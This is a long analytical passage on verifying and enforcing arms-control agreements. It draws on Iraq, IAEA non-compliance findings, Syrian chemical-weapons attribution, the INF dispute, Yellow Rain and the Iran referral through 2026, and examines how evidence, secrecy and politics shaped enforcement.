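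Once analysts believe this, finding nothing no longer reassures them. Trevan argued in 2002 that the lack of new discoveries after 1995 "really meant they were hiding things better". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an analyst is 80% sure a state has hidden weapons, and each search has a 10% chance of finding them if they exist. One empty search lowers the analyst's confidence only to 78%, but twenty independent ones lower it to about 33%. If the analyst instead assumes that spies warn the state before every search, confidence stays at 80% however many searches find nothing.

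That assumption was understandable, because Iraq had moved equipment ahead of inspectors and spied on them. Iraq's readmission of inspectors in 2002 was better evidence about its weapons. PBS (2004) reported that Charles Duelfer, who led the final stage of the American investigation, called it a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles. But he was speaking after the war, and a government that expected deception could easily have seen the readmission as another trick.

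Iraq's deception led other governments into opposite errors. Before 1991 they underestimated a real nuclear programme, and by 2003 they believed in weapons that Iraq had destroyed. Discovering the first error helped cause the second, because analysts had learned how much Iraq could hide. If inspectors had watched the destruction in 1991, Iraq would have had independent proof of it, but the inspectors would also have seen the size of the programmes that Iraq was trying to deny.

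## Weak reporting: vague findings, missing blame and secret evidence

The UN inspectors' reports on Iraq in early 2003 at least listed the weapons still unaccounted for, but other reports on suspected violations have left out more. The IAEA has described serious breaches without calling them non-compliance, chemical weapons inspectors have confirmed attacks without naming the attacker, and governments have accused others while keeping their evidence secret. Such omissions give an accused state something to dispute and its friends a defensible reason to wait.

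### No agreed definition of nuclear non-compliance

The IAEA Statute requires inspectors to report "any non-compliance", but no treaty text defines precisely which breaches qualify. By 2009 the IAEA Board had found five states in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya and Iran. Carlson, who then headed Australia's safeguards office, points out in *Defining Noncompliance* that the Board made these findings without an established definition.

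Read literally, the Statute makes a state non-compliant if it breaches any condition of its safeguards agreement. The Board does not apply it that way, because clerical errors would fill its agenda and the Security Council's. But if the Board waited for proof of a bomb programme, it would usually act too late. Carlson expects a state that faces exposure to keep inspectors out and then argue about whether its refusal counts as non-compliance.

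The standard safeguards agreement partly solves the problem of proof. The Board can report a state if the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no diversion occurred. VCDNP defines diversion as using nuclear material covered by a peaceful-use pledge for a purpose the agreement prohibits. On Carlson's reading, the IAEA only has to show that a state failed to declare material or an activity, that the omission was significant, and that the purpose was not clearly peaceful. The state then has to show its good intentions by cooperating fully.

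### South Korea and Egypt

In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that it had discovered undeclared laboratory experiments while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. Its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers and, years earlier, separated less than a gram of plutonium. The amounts were far too small for a bomb, but enriching uranium and separating plutonium are the two ways to make the material for one. In February 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare imported uranium, the design of a pilot plant, and experiments in which scientists irradiated and dissolved small amounts of uranium and thorium.

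*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, by Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, compares the wording of the agency's reports. Libya, which had admitted to a secret weapons programme, was "in breach of its obligation to comply", and the 2003 report on Iran used nearly the same phrase. South Korea had "failed to report" its experiments, which was "a matter of serious concern". Egypt's repeated failures were only "a matter of concern".

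The Board found Libya in non-compliance in March 2004. For South Korea and Egypt, it endorsed a "Chairman's Conclusion", a summary of its discussion that encouraged each state to keep cooperating, but adopted no resolution and made no finding. The Board must report every finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, so the lack of a report on either state could suggest that it saw none. Goldschmidt considers this an unfortunate precedent and believes that politics partly explains the South Korean decision. Iran later exploited the inconsistency in its own defence.

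The treatment of allies supports the suspicion that politics plays a part. The nuclear policy scholar James Acton observed that the United States raised few public concerns about South Korea, its ally, while it used international meetings to highlight violations elsewhere (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). The IAEA's annual report for 2005 did not discuss Egypt's case. According to Goldschmidt (2009), this omission gave the false impression that the agency had resolved it.

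### The case for discretion

Carlson explains the two decisions more favourably. In four of the seven cases he compares, the state did not obstruct inspectors after they found the breach.

| Factor | Romania | Libya | South Korea | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared production of fissile material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very small, no plutonium separated |
| Evidence of a weapons purpose | Yes | Yes | No | No |
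| Intention to scale up production | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Obstruction of inspectors | No | No | No | No |
| Finding of non-compliance | Yes | Yes | No | No |

This evidence suggests that the Board considered a state's intentions as well as what it had failed to declare. Inspectors can measure undeclared grams of plutonium, but someone has to judge whether a curious scientist made them or a weapons programme was starting. A rigid rule would send both cases to the Security Council and could make referrals look routine. Carlson therefore wants the Board to keep its discretion but exercise it under published guidelines, which Australia suggested in 2004. The Board had not adopted any by 2009.

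Goldschmidt proposes limiting the Board's discretion more tightly by counting any special report on a single state as a report of non-compliance unless it explicitly states otherwise. Critics expect IAEA officials to respond by moving awkward breaches into the annual safeguards report, where they would attract less attention. Goldschmidt thinks officials would not risk covering up what might later turn out to be a weapons programme, though his confidence is a little surprising given his own complaint about Egypt.

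He has a stronger argument in the Libyan case, which shows that a finding need not lead to punishment. The Board reported Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and praised it for cooperating. Within weeks the United States began to lift sanctions, and in 2008 Libya took a seat on the Council. The Arms Control Association's *Safeguards Noncompliance* quotes the IAEA's Director General in 2002 as calling for "zero tolerance" in all cases while accepting that responses might differ. The Board could have preserved that principle by treating South Korea in much the same way as Libya.

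### Syria's incomplete declaration

Governments agreed that using chemical weapons in Syria broke international law, but they argued about who had used them. For much of the war, the inspectors had no authority to determine who was responsible.

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, an area of suburbs near Damascus. UN inspectors already in Syria confirmed that sarin had been used, but they had no mandate to name the attacker. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn.

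Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships had removed the declared chemicals by mid-2014, and contractors finished destroying them in January 2016. This was a considerable achievement during a civil war, but it covered only what Syria had declared.

In April 2014 the OPCW set up a team to check Syria's declaration against documents, interviews and samples. The team found traces of nerve agents and their ingredients that the declaration could not explain. Syria repeatedly amended its account, usually after inspectors confronted it with a discrepancy. Of the 26 issues the team raised, 19 were still open when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

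### An investigation that could not name the attacker

Reports of chlorine attacks began in 2014. Chlorine has many civilian uses, so Syria did not have to give up its supplies, but the convention prohibits using any toxic chemical as a weapon. The OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether such attacks had happened, but its mandate did not allow it to name who was responsible.

Barring the mission from assigning blame made it easier to get Syria's consent, which the mission needed to work in government territory. Witnesses told the mission that they had heard helicopters before chlorine fell on their villages, and only the government's side had helicopters. But the mission could only report the testimony, not draw the obvious conclusion that the government's side was responsible.

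In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Islamic State for an attack with mustard agent. Western governments proposed sanctions based on these findings, but Russia and China vetoed them in February 2017.

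On 4 April 2017, sarin killed scores of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators compared impurities in samples from the attack with ingredients from Syria's declared stockpile, which the OPCW had analysed before they were destroyed. The match suggested that the sarin was made by the Syrian government's process. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town and could not vouch for how others had collected the samples. The lack of a visit did weaken the findings, but the area was dangerous and the chemical match was hard to dismiss.

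Russia cast its October 2017 veto two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out. In November it vetoed two more attempts to extend the investigation, and the mandate expired. The Fact-Finding Mission could still confirm attacks, but no international body could identify who was responsible.

### Attribution by the OPCW

Western governments moved the question to a body where Russia had no veto. At a special session in June 2018, the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that only the Security Council had that power. The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in 2019. It named a perpetrator when it had "reasonable grounds to believe" they were responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court would use.

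| Attack | Named perpetrator | Attribution | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, April 2014 | Syrian government | August 2016 | 2 years 4 months |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Syrian government | October 2017 | 7 months |
| Ltamenah, March 2017 | Syrian air force | April 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | Syrian air force | April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma, April 2018 | Syrian air force | January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
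| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Syrian air force | January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

The joint UN–OPCW investigation made the first two attributions, and the newer OPCW team made the other four. The Khan Shaykhun attribution was by far the fastest because an investigation with a mandate to assign blame already existed when the attack happened. The later attributions took longer partly because the OPCW team had to reconstruct attacks that were several years old, without access to the sites.

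Douma shows how an investigation can come under attack while attribution is pending. The Fact-Finding Mission concluded in March 2019 that someone had probably used chlorine there. Former inspectors then disputed how the OPCW had reached that conclusion, and Syria and Russia used leaked documents in a long campaign against the organisation. The OPCW defended its report, but it could not publish an account of who had dropped the gas cylinders, and how, until 2023.

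The report on Ltamenah led to the suspension of Syria's treaty rights in 2021. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did neither, so the members voted 87 to 15 to take away its vote in the organisation and its right to sit on the Council. The penalty came four years after the attacks and did Assad very little harm.

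Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew Assad. The new government promised to cooperate, the OPCW's Director-General visited Damascus in February 2025, and teams began visiting sites the next month. The OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the programme, several times as many as Syria had declared. Inspectors took samples, collected documents and interviewed people who had worked on the weapons. The evidence was incomplete because years of war, looting and Israeli air strikes had damaged some sites. The investigation team's January 2026 report on Kafr Zeita was its first with help from the Syrian authorities.

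### Why governments keep evidence secret

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says that the IAEA, like UNSCOM in Iraq, relies largely on tips from intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. According to Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, spies are better at detecting the first signs of cheating, while inspectors can visit the site and have the legitimacy to confirm or refute an accusation.

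Publishing evidence can help a government incriminate a violator, but it can also let that violator or others adapt, which may leave the government less able to learn more. Carnegie and Carson call this the "disclosure dilemma" in *Secrets in Global Governance*. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian forces then dug up the graves and scattered the evidence. In 1962, American photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba helped to build pressure on Moscow. But according to an early draft by Carnegie and Carson, the CIA concluded within months that publishing them had impaired its ability to collect intelligence.

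Removing the sensitive details does not solve the problem, because other governments know that an accuser may have reasons to lie and often need those details to be convinced. Carnegie and Carson suggest giving the full evidence to an international organisation that can keep it secret, check it and publish only a conclusion.

Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested this idea in *The Disclosure Dilemma* by studying the IAEA, which began accepting intelligence about member states in the early 1990s after missing Iraq's secret programme. They used CIA, IAEA and other archives to compile new data on when governments gave the agency intelligence, and examined all known nuclear proliferation cases. As the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

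The first result is easier to accept than the second, because a government will be more willing to share secrets with an agency that does not leak. It is difficult to attribute the fall in suspected facilities to secrecy, because the IAEA also gained wider rights of access in the 1990s and the end of the Cold War changed many states' reasons for wanting a bomb. The measure also counts suspected facilities, and suspicion depends partly on where intelligence agencies look.

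Confidential sharing also has drawbacks. A government can pass on evidence about its rivals and withhold evidence about its friends. Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's book, notes that the United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does, and that this has brought more scrutiny to Iran than to American allies such as Pakistan. The accused state also cannot respond to evidence it is not allowed to see.

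Leaks can also damage the arrangement. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document about Iran leaked by officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear work. Carnegie Endowment (2012) describes speculation in Vienna that the leakers wanted to prevent negotiations. The IAEA's Director General refused to confirm whether the agency knew of the document. The refusal protected the agency's sources, but outsiders couldn't tell whether inspectors took the document seriously.

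### When governments hide other states' violations

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) argues that a government may hide a violation to protect the rule that was broken, as well as to protect sources and methods. Publicity can weaken a rule in two ways. A neighbour that learns of a secret bomb programme may want a bomb for its own defence, and states farther away may conclude that cheating is more common and less shameful than they had thought.

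The study covers 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes that were active after 1967, when a general norm against new nuclear powers was taking shape. It uses declassified American documents to determine whether officials in Washington expected each state to give way under pressure, whether they feared that others would copy it, and whether they shared or hid what they knew.

| | Officials expected the state to give way | Officials did not expect it to give way |
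|---|---|---|
| Low risk of imitation | Algeria, Libya: disclosed | Argentina, Brazil: disclosed |
| High risk of imitation | North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq after 1990: disclosed | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990: hidden |

The United States hid the programme in all five cases where the violator was stubborn and the risk of imitation was high, and in none of the other eight. The evidence of motive is clearest in Israel's case. By 1969 American officials believed that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September 1969 Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding to keep quiet about the weapons.

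South Korea's first weapons programme, in the 1970s, had a different outcome. The United States had considerable leverage over Seoul, including loans for its nuclear industry and $225 million a year in military aid. It alerted possible suppliers and let officials talk to the press. South Korea suspended its plans for a reprocessing plant in January 1976 and the whole programme that December.

Carnegie and Carson also built a formal model of the choice. Suppose that a state hears of no violation but suspects that its rival may be arming. In simplified notation, it keeps to the rules as long as

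a(R − b) > (1 − a)(1 − s)(b + d − R)

The chance that the rival does not want a bomb is a, and the chance that the enforcing government is strong enough to make a violator back down is s. R is what the state gains by upholding the rule, b is what it would gain from a bomb in any case, and d is the extra security a bomb would give it against a nuclear-armed rival. The left side is the expected loss from arming against an innocent rival. The right side is the expected benefit of arming against a guilty one whose programme the enforcer has hidden. It includes 1 − s because a strong enforcer would have exposed the programme and stopped it.

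With invented values of 5 for R, 3 for b, 4 for d and 0.4 for a, a state that knew its rival had a bomb would build one too, because b + d is 7 and R is only 5. If the state hears nothing and s is 0.5, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.6, so it keeps complying. If s falls to 0.2, the right side rises to 0.96 and the state arms, even though nobody has announced a violation and there may not be one. The enforcer's silence therefore stops keeping other states in compliance once they expect it to hide violations. Carnegie and Carson suggest that the IAEA's stronger powers after 1991 may partly have been a reaction to such fears, since the United States had hidden what it knew about Iraq in the 1980s.

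The study rules out some simpler explanations. India and Iraq were not American allies, so Washington was not just protecting friends. Fear of looking weak does not fit either, because Washington exposed the Argentine and Brazilian programmes without expecting to stop them. But the study counts anything from a public accusation to a private word with another government as "disclosed", which makes the pattern look tidier than it was. Carnegie and Carson concede that several motives could explain the silence on Pakistan. Four of the five states whose programmes Washington hid were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, so the findings bear more on a general norm than on breaches of a treaty.

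### Russia's 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Russia inherited the Soviet obligations. In the dispute that ended the treaty, the accuser released its evidence a little at a time.

- In the late 2000s Russia began flight tests of a new cruise missile.
- In May 2013 American officials raised their concerns with Moscow in private.
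- In July 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of a violation but did not name the missile.
- In late 2017, after Russia had begun to deploy the missile, the United States identified it as the 9M729.
- In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, described how Russia had tested it.
- In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and on 2 August it left the treaty.

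According to Coats, Russia had tested the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then at less than 500 km from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Each kind of test could therefore look legal, and only someone who knew that both involved the same missile could recognize the violation. Releasing evidence of that would probably have revealed much about what American intelligence could see.

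For years Russia said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. American officials replied that they had privately given Moscow enough information to identify it, but other governments could not check who was right. Once the United States publicly named the missile, the 9M729, Russia could no longer use this excuse. It admitted the missile existed but claimed its range was 480 km. In January 2019 it showed journalists and foreign officers a launch container and a launcher. The United States and its main allies stayed away because parked equipment could not show how far the missile flew.

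Disclosure did bring the allies together. Some European governments had been reluctant to endorse an accusation they could not assess, but in November 2018 the Netherlands announced that its own intelligence confirmed the violation. The following week NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in violation. The Dutch statement probably helped because allies could accept it without trusting Washington.

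Protecting sources is a more plausible reason for the slow disclosure than the fear of imitation that kept Washington quiet about Israel, because few other states were bound by the treaty. But it was probably not the only reason. The Obama administration also hoped to bring Russia back into compliance and keep the treaty, and both aims favoured quiet diplomacy. Earlier disclosure probably would not have saved the treaty either. Russia had designed, tested and deployed the missile despite the risk of discovery, and it kept the missile after the evidence became public.

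### Yellow Rain

NATO governments had reason to be careful with American accusations. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, announced that the Soviet Union and its allies were using fungal toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong villagers who had fought on the American side, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, which they called yellow rain, and people then falling sick and dying. The United States later extended the charge to Afghanistan.

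When Haig spoke, the physical evidence was mainly a leaf and a stem from Cambodia on which a laboratory had detected the toxins. The United States published longer reports in 1982, but part of its case relied on classified intelligence. British and American military laboratories could not confirm the toxins in later samples. UN experts who investigated the charge could neither prove nor disprove it. American officials who interviewed the refugees again found that many accounts were second-hand or had changed.

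The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues proposed that the yellow spots were bee droppings, because under a microscope the spots were full of digested pollen. In 1984 they travelled to Thailand and saw swarms of wild honeybees release showers of yellow droppings over the forest. Bee droppings do not explain every report of illness, and some people still believe that attacks took place. The American government has never withdrawn its accusation that another state broke the Biological Weapons Convention, although it made the accusation on evidence that other laboratories could not reproduce.

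Roberts counts Yellow Rain among the reasons allies came to doubt American evidence, and later episodes reinforced the doubt. The Clinton administration failed to persuade other governments with its evidence on Iranian weapons programmes. It also failed to convince critics of its 1998 attack on a medicine factory in Sudan that the factory had been doing weapons work. An unproven charge can also make a true one less credible, as happened with Sverdlovsk.

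Roberts suspects that some governments question the evidence to avoid saying that they do not want to join in sanctions. These governments are hard to tell from those with honest doubts, particularly when the accuser will not show its evidence to either.

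## Iran: from inspectors' findings to the Security Council

IAEA inspectors collected much of the central evidence against Iran themselves, so other governments had less reason to doubt it than they had with Yellow Rain. Penalties still came slowly. The IAEA Board has twice found Iran in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council, and the second referral took more than twice as long as the first.

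| Step | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' first evidence | February 2003 | 2019 |
| Finding of non-compliance | September 2005 | June 2025 |
| Referral to the Security Council | February 2006 | September 2026 |
| New Council sanctions | December 2006 | None by late November 2026 |

Older sanctions did return in September 2025, but through snapback, a procedure that did not depend on the Board.

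### The first round, 2003 to 2006

On 21 February 2003, inspectors at Natanz in central Iran found a pilot enrichment plant ready to start operating. They also found that Iran had undeclared nuclear material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the level most power stations use, which is less than 5%, or to the roughly 90% needed for a bomb.

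- On 12 September 2003 the Board called on Iran, by consensus, to suspend enrichment work and give inspectors unrestricted access.
- In October the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany went to Tehran. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.
- In November the IAEA reported that Iran had breached its obligations, but did not use the word "non-compliance". The Board made no finding.
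- In November 2004 Iran agreed in Paris to a broader suspension while talks continued.
- In August 2005 Iran resumed work at Isfahan on converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges need.
- On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and put off the referral.
- On 4 February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council.
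- In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment by the end of August.
- On 23 December 2006 it imposed its first sanctions, in Resolution 1737.

Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department for most of this period, blames the decision of November 2003. Only the Council could make the Board's requests binding on Iran. He argues that "three crucial years were lost" and that by then the situation was practically irreversible. In November 2003 Iran had no working conversion plant, no working centrifuge plant at Natanz, and had not started building its heavy-water reactor at Arak, a type well suited to making plutonium. By April 2006 it had the conversion plant, was building the reactor, and had enriched a little uranium to about 3.5% in a set of 164 centrifuges.

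The argument for the European talks is that they restrained Iran's nuclear program and gave inspectors more access. Iran kept the Natanz centrifuges idle for most of the talks. According to the IAEA's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), it also applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006. Iran stopped applying the protocol the same month the Board reported the country to the Council, so inspectors had wider access during the talks than after the referral.

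But Iran used the time too. Hassan Rouhani, its chief negotiator, later said that Iran had installed equipment at Isfahan while the talks kept the atmosphere calm. The suspension seems to have delayed enrichment but not the construction of the plants needed for it.

An earlier referral might well have failed. Goldschmidt himself points out that for almost ten years the Council's sanctions were very limited and did not stop the programme. His best argument for earlier referral is that Iran had less to give up in 2003, because it is easier for a government to agree not to open a plant than to close one.

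### How snapback works

By 2010 the Council had passed six resolutions on Iran. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the Council agreed to suspend the resolutions. The deal's main aim was to ensure that for 15 years Iran would need at least a year to make a weapon. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto the return of sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore changed what the Council would vote on:

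1. A government that takes part in the deal notifies the Council that Iran is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions suspended.
3. If no member proposes such a resolution, the Council's president must do so.
4. The resolution needs nine votes in favour and no veto.
5. If it fails, the old sanctions return when the 30 days are over.

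Although a single permanent member can normally block sanctions, under snapback it could block relief from them, and no member could veto their return.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most of the Council replied that it had given up that right by leaving. In February 2021 Iran again stopped applying the Additional Protocol. It also stopped following modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The right to use snapback expired on 18 October 2025.

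### The finding of June 2025

The second round began in 2019, when inspectors started detecting uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board's resolution of 12 June, names three of them: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency concluded that these three had belonged to a secret, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, then moved items to places the agency still does not know.

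Iran maintained that it had declared everything. According to a joint Western statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), it also demolished whole buildings at key moments in the investigation, although the agency had asked it to preserve them. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board passed five resolutions asking Iran to cooperate.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, and that the case raised questions for the Security Council. But to give Iran more time, it postponed the report that would formally refer the case. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) gives the vote as 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. Iran responded by announcing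 a new enrichment site.

The breach concerned older material that Iran would not explain. Iran's best-known stockpile, 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, was not the basis for the finding, because Iran had declared it and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. That stockpile still alarmed the agency, since no other state without nuclear weapons had produced uranium at that level.

### Air strikes and the loss of access

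Israel attacked the next day. The IAEA's June 2026 report gives most of the dates that followed:

- On 13 June 2025 Israel began 12 days of strikes, and the agency stopped its inspections.
- On 22 June the United States attacked three nuclear facilities. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.
- On 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency.
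- On 9 September Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections at all declared facilities.
- On 20 November the Board asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's stockpile and its obligations under the restored UN resolutions. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.
- On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a wider war. The agency stopped its inspections a second time.
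- From 1 to 3 June 2026 inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In 2026 the agency saw further damage in satellite images, including to the entrance buildings of a plant at Natanz and to a heavy-water production plant. However, Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports no major strikes on nuclear sites since 2025.

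Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month. Since June 2025, the IAEA has been unable to say how much enriched uranium Iran has, in what form, or where. The 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, as Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In February 2026, the agency noticed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Iran refused the agency's request to visit.

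The agency knows even less about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran first told inspectors about it in June 2025, much later than it would have under modified Code 3.1. The inspectors cancelled their first visit because the Israeli strikes began on the day it was due. Iran has since reported that the plant also came under attack. The agency cannot check this because it does not know exactly where the plant is, and it does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

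### Snapback in use

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the right to use it expired. The deadline probably influenced their timing more than anything Iran did that summer.

In September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions suspended. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it failed without a veto. On 26 September the Council also rejected a proposal from Russia and China to delay the sanctions until 18 April 2026 (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The sanctions returned on 28 September, a month after the Europeans acted.

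Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the Europeans had not properly followed the deal's dispute procedure. Russia also maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has finished with the Iranian nuclear question. It objected to the Council's June 2026 meeting on the work of the revived sanctions committee. According to UN Transcripts, Britain replied that snapback was complete and six resolutions were back in force.

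On 17 September 2026, the dispute led Russia and China to veto a US proposal to extend the mandate of the expert panel that helps the committee monitor the sanctions. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports 11 votes in favour and two abstentions. Snapback had avoided a veto on the sanctions themselves, but the panel's mandate still depended on ordinary Council votes. Any later treaty that copies snapback would also need to restore sanctions monitoring automatically.

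Sanctions also depend on governments being willing to apply them. China has long been the main buyer of Iranian oil, so its refusal to recognise the sanctions weakens them considerably.

### From finding to referral

The Board postponed its report on Iran five times between June 2025 and June 2026. The table shows the four resolutions it passed on Iran from June 2025 to September 2026.

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained |
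|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance and postponed the referral | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Asked for reports on the stockpile and the restored UN resolutions | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Recalled the finding and regretted that Iran had not corrected the breach | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Referred Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, the day before the first attack, and recalled that finding in its June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal of access after the strikes. The date matters because Iran's foreign ministry argues that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks. The attacks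 cannot have caused violations the Board had already found, though they could explain part of what Iran has withheld since.

The June 2026 resolution added a new complaint that for a year Iran had not let the agency verify its declared uranium. The Board called access "essential and urgent" but again did not refer Iran to the Security Council. That summer the United States and Iran announced a memorandum to end the war and set a 60-day period for nuclear talks, which ended in August without a deal. In the three months before the September meeting, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility.

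France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States then argued that the IAEA Statute required the Board to report Iran's non-compliance. Their statement, published in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), lists each postponement and concludes that more time was unlikely to change Iran's course. They had proposed the first postponement themselves. Because the duty to report has no deadline, these governments could offer delay as an incentive in 2025 and still argue in 2026 that the Board was obliged to report.

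Support for the Western texts grew by two votes despite the bombing. The Board's membership did not change between June and September 2026, so the extra votes came from governments that had abstained. Russia, China and Niger opposed both resolutions.

The referral itself added little pressure. The board asked Grossi to send the resolutions and his latest report to the Council and the General Assembly, and IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that the referral imposed no sanctions. The Council discussed the case in late October, over Russia's objection that the meeting had no legal basis. In 2006, a referral led to sanctions within eleven months because Russia and China were willing to vote for them.

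When the Board met again on 19 November 2026, Grossi reported that Bushehr was the only facility his inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Negotiations between Iran and the United States were deadlocked, and speculation about new strikes was growing.

### Whether inspectors can work under attack

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said in September 2026 safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible". Two weeks earlier, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, had demanded an approved protocol for wartime inspections, as the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV reported in *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

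The danger is real enough that the agency withdrew its own staff. But Iran had agreed in Cairo to procedures for the bombed sites and then cancelled them. It also hosted inspectors at Bushehr in June and September 2026, after several attacks on the site, one of which damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Najafi said in June that the agency had access to "all unaffected facilities". But the agency's report lists ten facilities outside Bushehr that the 2025 strikes had not damaged, and inspectors had not been able to visit any of them in the reporting period.

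Iran has a stronger argument that inspections could provide intelligence to its enemies. To account for the missing uranium, inspectors would have to establish where it is, and the United States wants that information. In November 2026 Iran asked the Board whether the demand for immediate inspections was anything but an attempt to gather intelligence for another attack, according to Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran also cited an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

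This is an unusually direct form of the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. Managed access offers little help, because Iran wants to keep the location of the material secret, and that is exactly what the agency needs to verify. A promise of confidentiality may not reassure Iran either, because the Associated Press based its November account on a confidential IAEA report.

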